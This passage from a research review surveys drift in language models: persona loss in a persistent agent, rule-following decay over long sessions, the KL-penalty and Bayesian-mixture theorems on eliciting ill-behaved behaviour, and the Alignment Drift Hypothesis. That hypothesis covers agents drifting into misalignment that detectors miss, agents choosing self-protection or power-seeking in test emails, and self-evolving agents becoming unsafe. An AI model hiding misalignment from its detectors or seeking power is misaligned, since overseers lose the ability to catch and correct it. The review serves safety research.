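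Simulating a student with ADHD is also very different from running a shop's customer-service bot. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms or none because earlier work had found little drift in them. A persona close to a model's default behaviour may need fewer reminders. In the conversations without messages, the score was still falling at turn 28. This experiment therefore did not show the levelling off that Dongre and colleagues describe, although the two groups measured different things.

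### An agent that lost its persona

Persistent agents, which run for days and resume saved conversations, can lose an instruction entirely. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as though Paul were somebody else. It also denied that it could contact the user on Discord, the chat service they were then using. Before this, it had been answering "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check whether anything needs its attention. The failure looked like session drift, with the repetitive messages gradually displacing the persona.

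Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found a different cause. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to resend the system prompt each time. Paul's software included the persona when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact.

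Fraile Navarro then tested both arrangements on the same model. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed, even after 15 heartbeats. With the persona supplied only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and one heartbeat was enough to cause a failure. Some of these failures may have occurred because other instructions, such as those about heartbeats and Discord, disappeared along with the persona. But in 31 of the 40 sessions the agent treated Paul as someone else, as in the original incident.

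Putting the persona back in the system prompt worked every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five conversations where the agent had already begun to treat Paul as someone else. Contradicting the agent was much less reliable. Only 13 of 37 affected agents returned to normal conversation when the user did this, and the recovery could be superficial. When a follow-up asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their system prompt.

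Conversation history could sometimes make up for the missing prompt. When a human exchange rich in details of the persona came just before the prompt was lost, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The study covers one model and one software system, but it gives operators a good reason to send the persona on every turn. It is weaker evidence that the system prompt is the best place for the persona, because Fraile Navarro compared agents with and without the persona text but did not test the same text in user messages.

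### Forgetting an instruction and outweighing it

Software that shortens old conversations to save space can lose instructions in the same way. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a memory system that compresses earlier replies but keeps standing instructions in a separate section at the front. Without that section, the system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

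More often, the model breaks an instruction that is in its context. It may have failed to pick the instruction out of a long text, or it may have given it too little weight against conflicting text. Restating the instruction makes it easier to find, but solves the second problem only if the new copy outweighs the conflicting text.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found signs that identifying the relevant rule and handling conflicts between the user and the system prompt are separate problems. They compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The reasoning model did much better on tests where it had to find a relevant rule among irrelevant material, but its advantage was smaller on tests where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt.

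Mu and colleagues also tested how competing text gains influence by putting 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, between the system prompt and the final request. Adding more examples did not make the system prompt harder to follow when they were all in one user message. But more examples did more harm when they were laid out as a conversation in which the assistant had apparently done the task each time, so length alone can't explain the difference.

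Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. They gave four open models from Google and Meta an instruction and a conversation of up to 50 turns. They edited the assistant's earlier replies to make two versions of almost equal length, one in which every reply followed the instruction and one in which every reply broke it. Models were far more likely to comply after a history of compliant replies, and the effect was larger in longer conversations. This suggests that one lapse can make the next more likely, so an operator may do better to correct lapses early or delete them from the history than to leave them in and add reminders.

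Users' messages can have a similar effect. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models gave less priority to the system prompt in longer conversations, especially when users had contradicted it twice.

Sometimes labelling the conversation more clearly is enough to reduce drift. When two models talk to each other, one may begin to speak in the other's role. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) reduced this by showing each model a history that marked which lines were its own and which were its partner's. With an ordinary transcript, human checkers found the problem in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the relabelled history, they found none. Persona drift also decreased, though more modestly. The weights and the wording of the conversation stayed the same, so the improvement came from the labelling.

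Another approach is to increase the model's attention to the system prompt, so that the prompt has more effect on each token the model generates. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tests this on a small Qwen model instructed to answer only in French. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user, and throughout 84% to 91% with extra attention to the system prompt. There were only 32 conversations per setting, so chance could explain the difference. Mu and colleagues saw little improvement from a similar technique.

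Extra attention also made the model more likely to start writing about the instruction itself. In a separate test with long single answers, the share in which this happened rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler after a story had ended. Like activation capping, which limits how far a model's internal state can move, the technique requires access to the model's internals, so most customers of a commercial service can't use it.

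### Where to put instructions, and how many to give

Developers train models to give system prompts priority over user messages, but the results vary. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on realistic system prompts, and it then followed system prompts better than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on every test. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model, also did worse than the small Llama on every test. R1's published format places the system prompt before the conversation, with no marker to identify it. An operator who changes models therefore can't assume that the new model will follow the same prompt as reliably.

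The system prompt also isn't always the best place for an instruction. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five recent models up to 160 rules for a short essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports a stronger effect in models that speak aloud, most of which could not follow instructions about speaking style in a system message. These tests used first replies, so they don't show which position works better late in a conversation. OpenDev's software and Leins and colleagues both put reminders in user messages, close to the next reply.

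Operators also can't keep adding a rule for every new failure. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of its essays when given ten, but in only 24% when given 40. With 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2% of its essays. This is a demanding standard, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. Mu and colleagues found a similarly steep drop in earlier models with at most 20 rules, in a text-based game without long contexts or conflicting instructions. OpenDev avoids some of this problem by sending only the rule that matters for the next decision, but the software then has to recognise when each rule applies.

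A detailed system prompt can suppress unwanted habits that a model learned in post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for such habits in Claude models, with and without the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. With the prompts in place, the search found far fewer problems, and they were harder to reproduce, but some habits remained.

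## The case that neither method can remove drift

People who hold this view accept that training and prompts can make unwanted behaviour much rarer, but argue that it never quite disappears and that a long enough conversation or series of updates can bring it back. Their case rests more on mathematics than on experiments, so much of the disagreement is about whether its assumptions fit real models.

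### Why RLHF leaves bad answers possible

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, derives the best possible policy in a few lines. The derivation starts by defining

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

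Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

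With finite rewards, the exponential factor is never zero, so π* can make a bad answer rarer but can't rule it out. Suppose a bad answer starts with a probability of 0.01, every alternative scores 5 points higher, and β is 0.5. Moving to π* multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. Its probability falls to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.2 million.

Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 would lower the same answer's probability further, to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But a weaker penalty also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores a bad answer one point too high, that answer becomes about 7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 0.5, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm from such errors grows exponentially as β shrinks.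 Developers therefore can't make the bad answer as rare as they would like just by weakening the penalty.

Some researchers value the same property. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every initially possible action possible, and presents this as protection against mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers.

### When a small probability is small enough

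Defenders of training can reply that safety has never required a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, so the derivation would apply equally to a model that nobody ever saw misbehave. A fixed probability also isn't drift. In the example, the bad answer is as likely on the thousandth day as on the first, unless something else changes.

Whether one in 2.2 million is small enough depends on the number of opportunities as well as the harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the chance of at least one bad output in n queries as

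1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance of a bad output on the first query, and so on. If every query has the probability from the example, the chance is about 37% after a million queries and 99% after ten million. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, although only a few of those would invite any particular kind of bad answer.

In practice the probability varies from query to query, and much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. Even so, a developer can use these forecasts to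 judge whether training has made failures rare enough.

Real training also falls short of π*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared three common training algorithms with the theoretical optimum, using a small model that summarized Reddit posts and a larger one that had to respond safely to harmful requests. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, all three algorithms gained much less reward than the optimum. Only best-of-N, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close, and at the largest divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

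Developers therefore can't use the formula to work out how likely a particular bad answer is in a real model, and knowing only that the answer is possible gives them very little help in judging whether the model is safe to use.

### A conversation as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives another interpretation of the formula. Bayesian inference revises a prior belief in light of evidence. In RLHF, the original model's probabilities serve as the prior and the reward serves as the evidence. If training can shift a model's probabilities in this way, the text of a conversation might shift them back.

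Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about this possibility. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ and P₊ are probability distributions over text, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the conversation starts. A model learns from many sources of text, some polite and some abusive, and the mixture comes from sorting those sources into two groups, so the components need not be separate parts of the network. This description fits findings that post-training ties models only loosely to their assistant persona.

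As the conversation grows, the weights change by Bayes' rule. After n sentences, the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one are

w/(1 − w) × P₋(s₁ … sₙ)/P₊(s₁ … sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the sentences. Suppose that w is one in a million, and that each sentence is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely under the ill-behaved component. The logarithm of the odds starts at −13.8 and rises by 0.5 with every sentence, so the two components reach even odds after about 28 sentences. The table also shows what happens if better training cuts the starting weight to one in a trillion.

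| Sentences | Weight of ill-behaved component, starting at one in a million | Weight of ill-behaved component, starting at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 28 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 36 | 98.5% | 0.007% |
| 56 | over 99.9% | 59% |

Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer only doubles the number of sentences before the model becomes mostly ill-behaved, because that number depends on the logarithm of w, the component's starting weight. The change is also abrupt. If w is one in a million, the model would seem almost perfectly well-behaved for the first 15 sentences and be mostly ill-behaved by the 30th.

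The theorem covers any starting weight above zero. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the ill-behaved component always averages below some negative level. They prove that a text exists which brings the whole model's average to within ε of that level, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here d is the average evidence per sentence, which is 0.5 in the example. With ε at 0.1 and w at one in a million, the limit is 35 sentences.

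Further theorems cover the usual defences. A system prompt counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the text needed to outweigh it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The model's own good replies in a conversation count the same way. This is consistent with Robinette and colleagues' finding that a history of compliant replies makes further compliance more likely. If the software generates 1,000 answers and sends the best, the limit in the example rises by about 14 sentences. These defences delay the failure but do not rule it out, although Wolf and colleagues note that capping prompt length could in theory be a safeguard.

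Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that instead. When they gave the original model text written by the copy, its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences. An extra prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The text was very strong evidence, as they estimated d at between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they studied, compared with 0.5 in the example above.

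### Whether ordinary conversations contain such text

The theorem proves that suitable text exists, but not that it occurs in use. A customer who asks about a late parcel writes sentences that are about equally likely under both components, so the odds of bad behaviour barely change. If the sentences are more typical of well-behaved text, those odds fall as the conversation goes on. The theorem therefore describes a model under attack better than one in everyday use. It is relevant to session drift mainly when an ordinary conversation keeps moving in one direction, as when a user grows steadily more hostile or a role-play becomes darker.

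Regular reminders also work better in this model than the sceptics' conclusion suggests. The theorem about system prompts covers only a fixed text at the start of the conversation, which enough later text will always outweigh. But an operator can add reminders throughout the session, and if each one cancels the evidence that has built up since the last, the odds need never become even. In the example, a reminder sent every ten sentences would be enough if it carried ten times the evidence of an ordinary sentence.

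The theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every possible text. A character that behaves badly in some conversations but recovers when somebody corrects it doesn't meet this condition. Nobody has shown that a real model contains a component that meets it.

The example assumes that the fiftieth sentence counts as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how evidence adds up in three small open models. They gave each model up to 128 examples in its context of an assistant answering in a certain character, then measured how often the model answered in that character. With more examples, the probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, as the Bayesian account predicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions of a formula of this kind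 had a correlation of 0.98 with results it had not been fitted to.

But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. In the formula, the log odds equal a starting value plus a multiple of N^(1−a), where N is the number of examples and a is a discount above zero. If a were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of the length, so the 28 sentences in the earlier example would become about 760 and the 56 sentences about 3,050. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer would then quadruple the length of text needed instead of doubling it, so lowering its starting weight would be more useful than the theorem suggests. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may weaken with length and that this would change how the length needed depends on w. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that pointed towards the same character, so their results don't show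 how models weigh the mixed evidence of a normal conversation.

Training might also reduce d, the evidence per sentence, which would help far more than reducing w. In the original example, cutting w to a tenth adds fewer than five sentences to the original 28, while cutting d to a tenth raises the number to about 276.

There is some evidence that RLHF does the opposite. Wolf and colleagues estimated d to be about five times as high for the RLHF-trained model as for one that had only been pre-trained. If training lowered the starting weight from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised d from 0.1 to 0.5, the bad behaviour would be 10,000 times rarer at the start of a conversation, but the components would reach even odds after 28 sentences instead of 46. Wolf and colleagues only conjecture that RLHF raises d, because their estimates depend on the fine-tuned substitute.

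Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. They found instead that the training lowered the starting probability of unwanted behaviour but did not change how readily examples in the context brought it back. In tiny models they built for the study, heavier post-training changed more than the starting probabilities. They suggest that developers may still use too little computing on post-training, relative to pre-training, to get this effect. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well, so they don't claim that language models are Bayesian. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, treats whether there can be a mathematical guarantee against harmful behaviour as an open question.

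### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A model that nobody changes after release can drift only within a session, but many systems keep changing through new training or a long-term memory that grows as they work. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) discuss such changes in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if developers rely on "fixed and unreliable metrics", even when they select for apparent alignment at every step.

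The first argument is an analogy with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and the random motion of molecules gradually spreads the heat out. An aligned system is also an unusual arrangement, because most random changes to its weights or memory would make it fit its specification less well. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Similarly, developers can keep correcting a system, but a fixed set of tests may become less useful the more they use it for selection. Clymer and colleagues compare this to how models learn to exploit a fixed reward model during training.

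They then raise an objection to their own analogy. If developers remove every system that fails a test, a drifting system can survive only by becoming misaligned in a way that the tests miss. Such hidden misalignment is also an unusual arrangement, so the analogy gives no more reason to expect drift from alignment to hidden misalignment than the reverse.

One proposed reason is the counting argument, which makes three claims about the space of possible settings of a model's weights. The first is that settings that give hidden misalignment take up far more of this space than settings that give alignment. The second is that a path connects the two kinds of setting along which the model's training score stays good. The third is that after many training steps, a model tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested any of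 these claims. If the second alone is false, a model would have to score worse in training on the way to hidden misalignment, and ordinary training would push it back.

### Two toy models of drift

Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 initially aligned agents to study how fast drift might happen. Each agent has a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. At each step, some agents drift, and developers replace the misaligned ones they can detect with new aligned agents. The new agents copy their chance of drifting and their detectability from values in the current population.

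Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents most prone to drift tend to drift first. After n steps, most agents whose chance of drifting per step is well above 1/n have already drifted, so the rate among the rest is around 1/n. The sum of 1/n over many steps grows like a logarithm. For example, if alignment falls by 3 percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it falls by about 3 more by step 40 and another 3 by step 80.

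The speed of drift depended heavily on the starting population. The population soon became stable when many agents had almost no chance of drifting, but with fewer such agents, undetectable misalignment had more time to build up first. The simulation assumes that an undetectable agent that drifts can never return or be caught, and that the developers' tests never improve, so the eventual decline follows directly from its assumptions. It is therefore more informative about how fast drift happens than about whether it happens.

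The second toy model represents training by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's weights to improve its score. The toy model's four parameters are capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and a high reading on the detector. It also occasionally lowers alignment slightly, to represent a batch of data that happens to encourage bad behaviour.

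Without noise, the detector's reading is alignment plus bias, capped at 100%. Training can therefore raise the reading by increasing either one, and it increases both equally. Suppose alignment starts at 100% with no bias, and a push lowers it by two points. The reading drops to 98%, and training brings it back to 100% by adding one point to alignment and one to bias, which leaves alignment at 99%. After 50 such rounds, alignment would be down to 50%, but the detector would still read 100%.

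Noise causes a similar problem even when nothing pushes alignment down. The detector sometimes gives a false alarm about a perfectly aligned model, and training then increases the bias, which makes alarms rarer. As a result, more real misalignment can go unnoticed.

Both effects depend on the assumption that the bias does not reduce the model's capability. A real model might need the same features that a lie detector uses, so a change that evades the detector could make the model worse at writing code. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a large enough penalty kept the model aligned. The toy model's result therefore depends on how much capability a model loses by evading its detectors, which cannot be derived from the equations.

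### Why the authors doubt their hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test the first half of the hypothesis, that models drift if nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on ordinary instruction-following examples that neither encouraged nor discouraged good behaviour. They then gave the model email scenarios in which it could protect itself or gain power by acting dishonestly or illegally. Its behaviour hardly changed. When they did the same with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They couldn't explain the difference between the models and called the results inconclusive.

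Other evidence made them more doubtful. DeepSeek had not trained its reasoning model R1-Zero to be harmless or honest, so under the hypothesis it should be especially likely to become misaligned, but its written reasoning seemed mostly benign. The bad behaviour they had seen in other models usually looked like a character from the pre-training data or something that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than a goal acquired through random change. They concluded that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, and guessed that it will turn out to be either wrong or harmless in practice.

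They are less sure about future systems, which may be modified many more times and be better at hiding misalignment. But developers will be able to put far more AI labour into finding it, and systems that drift quickly will tend to be removed first. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI that starts out benign could develop dangerous motivations during deployment, and that this is the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developers in the near future.

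The hypothesis is about hidden and dangerous goals, but drift can be much more ordinary. A reader commenting on the post by Clymer and colleagues argued that damage to a model's fine-tuning would most likely return it towards its pre-trained behaviour. The model might then become incoherent or unreliable without gaining new goals. This would still be drift from the developer's specification, but the developer would probably notice it sooner than a hidden goal.

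### Agents that change themselves

Experiments from 2026 give the first half of the hypothesis more support than Clymer and colleagues had. *SEABench* (2026) tests self-evolving agents, which modify themselves as they gain experience. Across three underlying models, these agents had safety failures in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%), compared with 833 (about 24%) for the same agents without self-evolution. The self-evolving agents also completed more tasks in nearly every comparison, so they became less safe as they became more capable. The test cases came from a procedure designed to stress the agents, so failure rates in normal use could be much lower.

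*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline over as many as 800 steps, even when the agents learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too much. This suggests that developers can correct such drift, but that doing so makes the agents somewhat less useful. Neither study tests the second half of the hypothesis. Developers would have to keep correcting the same agents against a fixed set of tests until the corrections stopped working.

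*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) applies the entropy argument to societies of agents that learn from one another. It concludes that such a society can't keep evolving in complete isolation and stay equally safe. The paper proposes ending the isolation through outside feedback and oversight. Clymer and colleagues point out that outside input also works against entropy, which need not rise on Earth while the sun keeps supplying energy. The hypothesis assumes that the tests stay fixed, so it likewise doesn't apply to developers who keep finding new failures and writing new tests for them, as OpenAI does.

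## Whether behaviour drifts further as a session gets longer

Behaviour could drift in at least three ways during a session. It could decline steadily, shift early and then stay where it is, or remain stable until something in the context, such as an earlier mistake, sets off a change. If the decline is steady, the service's operator needs to add reminders throughout a session or limit its length. A ten-minute test would be enough to reveal an early shift. If particular content causes the change, software should look for that content instead of counting turns.

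A longer session gives a model more chances to fail, but this counts as drift only if later replies are more likely to fail than earlier ones.

### Instruction drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired two copies of the same chatbot and gave each a different system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." After eight rounds of conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and generated a new answer. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the system prompt, for instance by detecting whether it was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so they couldn't affect later rounds.

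Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could infer only from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt. Before a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights in each head add up to one. In one head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of the weight dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model wrote a single answer. The growing length of the context doesn't explain this by itself, because it would lower the prompt's share no matter who wrote the extra text. Li and colleagues proposed that a user's text moves the model's internal state in new directions, while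 the model's own text mostly doesn't. They acknowledged that they had shown only that attention and compliance fell together.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and scales down attention to everything else. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, at settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by the same amount. Split-softmax did at least as well overall and used no extra context. It worked better early in a conversation, while repetition worked better later. The improvement doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift, since extra attention to an instruction could improve compliance whatever the original cause.

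### Steady decline in following rules

Some newer models also decline over a session. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) took 12 models through a scripted website-debugging session. At the second turn, each model read a file containing eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and software checked it against the rules.

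In one version of the test, descriptions of 20 extra tools added about 10,000 tokens to the context. In that version, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Two of the three other models for which Gamage tracked individual rules showed a similar difference, while Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule at any length.

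Models keep following requirements better than prohibitions as a session gets longer, possibly because they copy their own earlier replies. A model told to include an incident number has ten examples to copy after ten replies. Replies that avoid bullet points set a much less obvious pattern, and one lapse gives the model an example of the wrong behaviour.

Gamage also replaced the tool descriptions with neutral padding for two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra failures, even though the padding was slightly longer. Gamage did not run this control on the models with the clearest decline, so length may have mattered more for them. Across the study, failures became more common as the number of tokens grew, but the number of turns made no clear difference. All eight rules concerned formatting or wording, and Gamage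 hasn't tested whether rules with more serious consequences weaken at the same rate.

Average compliance can also decline smoothly when individual sessions change suddenly. Suppose a model told to avoid bullet points has a 5% chance of starting to use them at each turn, and never stops once it has started. About 60% of sessions would still comply after 10 turns and 36% after 20. The average would fall steadily, but each session that failed would do so in a single turn.

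### An early shift in real coding sessions

Scripted conversations are a poor guide to how a coding agent behaves over hours of work. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions donated by 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most were software projects, and the longest had 2,484 user turns.

Ding and colleagues copied each session at chosen points and asked the copy an unrelated question, which left the original session unchanged. Their main test used five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer scored 3 if it disclaimed personal preferences and 0 if it named a favourite without qualification. The scale therefore measures a model's manner rather than whether it does harm.

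As a control, they asked the same questions after filler text with the same number of characters and turns as the real session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

The widest comparison used one representative session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, counting each user or agent message as a step. Of 23 models from ten organizations, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was tested at only one point in the session. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it appeared stable partly because it was already stating preferences freely after filler, where it scored only 0.88.

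A separate test of four Claude models found that the shift can come early in a session. The test measured drift gaps, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
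| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The first message of the session was enough to shift Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 shifted within 25 steps, and none of the models changed much between step 100 and step 1,500.

The larger study of all 57 sessions found the same pattern in the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The gap was already there a tenth of the way through a session and then shrank slightly. But most snapshots seem to have contained a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so late snapshots were not much longer than early ones. When Ding and colleagues used the full history instead, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.18), so a modest increase is still possible.

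Compressing the context did not reliably reset the shift either. When a session becomes too long, a coding agent's software replaces older text with a summary. Across 169 such compressions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This may be because the summaries are still about coding work.

### Why unrelated sessions matter

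Ding and colleagues then gave Sonnet 5 text from an unrelated session, or the original session with its text shuffled. Both produced almost the same shift as the unaltered original, with average differences of less than 0.02 points. The shift is therefore more likely to be a general effect of reading real work than the result of a particular series of exchanges, which an unrelated session should not have reproduced. A user who starts a fresh session to escape the shift may see it return as soon as the work begins.

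Length may still play a part. Real sessions lowered Sonnet 5's score by 0.68 compared with no earlier text, but by only 0.20 compared with meaningless text. If the two figures are directly comparable, meaningless text alone lowered the score by 0.48.

The choice of judge also affects the results. The average gap for Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judging models, with a combined estimate of 0.04. The ranking of models was more consistent. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 showed more drift than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every judge. Newer models are not always more stable by this measure. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all, at 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

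Most of the 23 models were also reading a transcript that Claude had written, so the comparison shows how they react to another model's work, not how they would drift over a long session of their own.

The practical effects were narrow. Models lost no accuracy on simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, and little on questions about their identity. Some models became worse at following a request for a single command with no explanation. Haiku 4.5's compliance was 53 percentage points lower after real sessions than after filler. In a test of Sonnet 4.6, compliance with requests for an exact output, such as one specified line of data, was unaffected. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models by safety. Some developers may prefer an assistant with opinions, so whether a stated preference counts as drift depends on what the developer wants.

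### A single exchange that changed the answers

Ding and colleagues brought the scores back up by inserting a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor, once after the session text. The anchor states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then shows an example of an answer consisting only of a command. They compared it with placebos that had the same four-message format but did not mention the assistant's character. The table gives average scores for Sonnet 5.

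| Text inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

All three placebos helped, so part of the benefit comes from any short, orderly exchange. The anchor's wording added about 0.9 points over the unit-conversion placebo, as expected, since it includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences and most of the test questions prompt the model to state preferences or feelings. On separate tests of output format, where this wording was irrelevant, compliance rose from 82% to 90% with the anchor and to 89% with a placebo.

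The anchor also changed models that hadn't drifted. Opus 4.1's score rose to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler. This looks more like the model following a new instruction than returning to normal behaviour.

Still, the instruction's effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 kept a perfect score through 20 later turns, and Sonnet 5's score remained high about 100 messages after the anchor. The effect of restating the session's original goal faded over the same distance. Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply, so their results can't show whether a reminder left in the context would have stayed effective for as long.

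### Agents that lose sight of a goal

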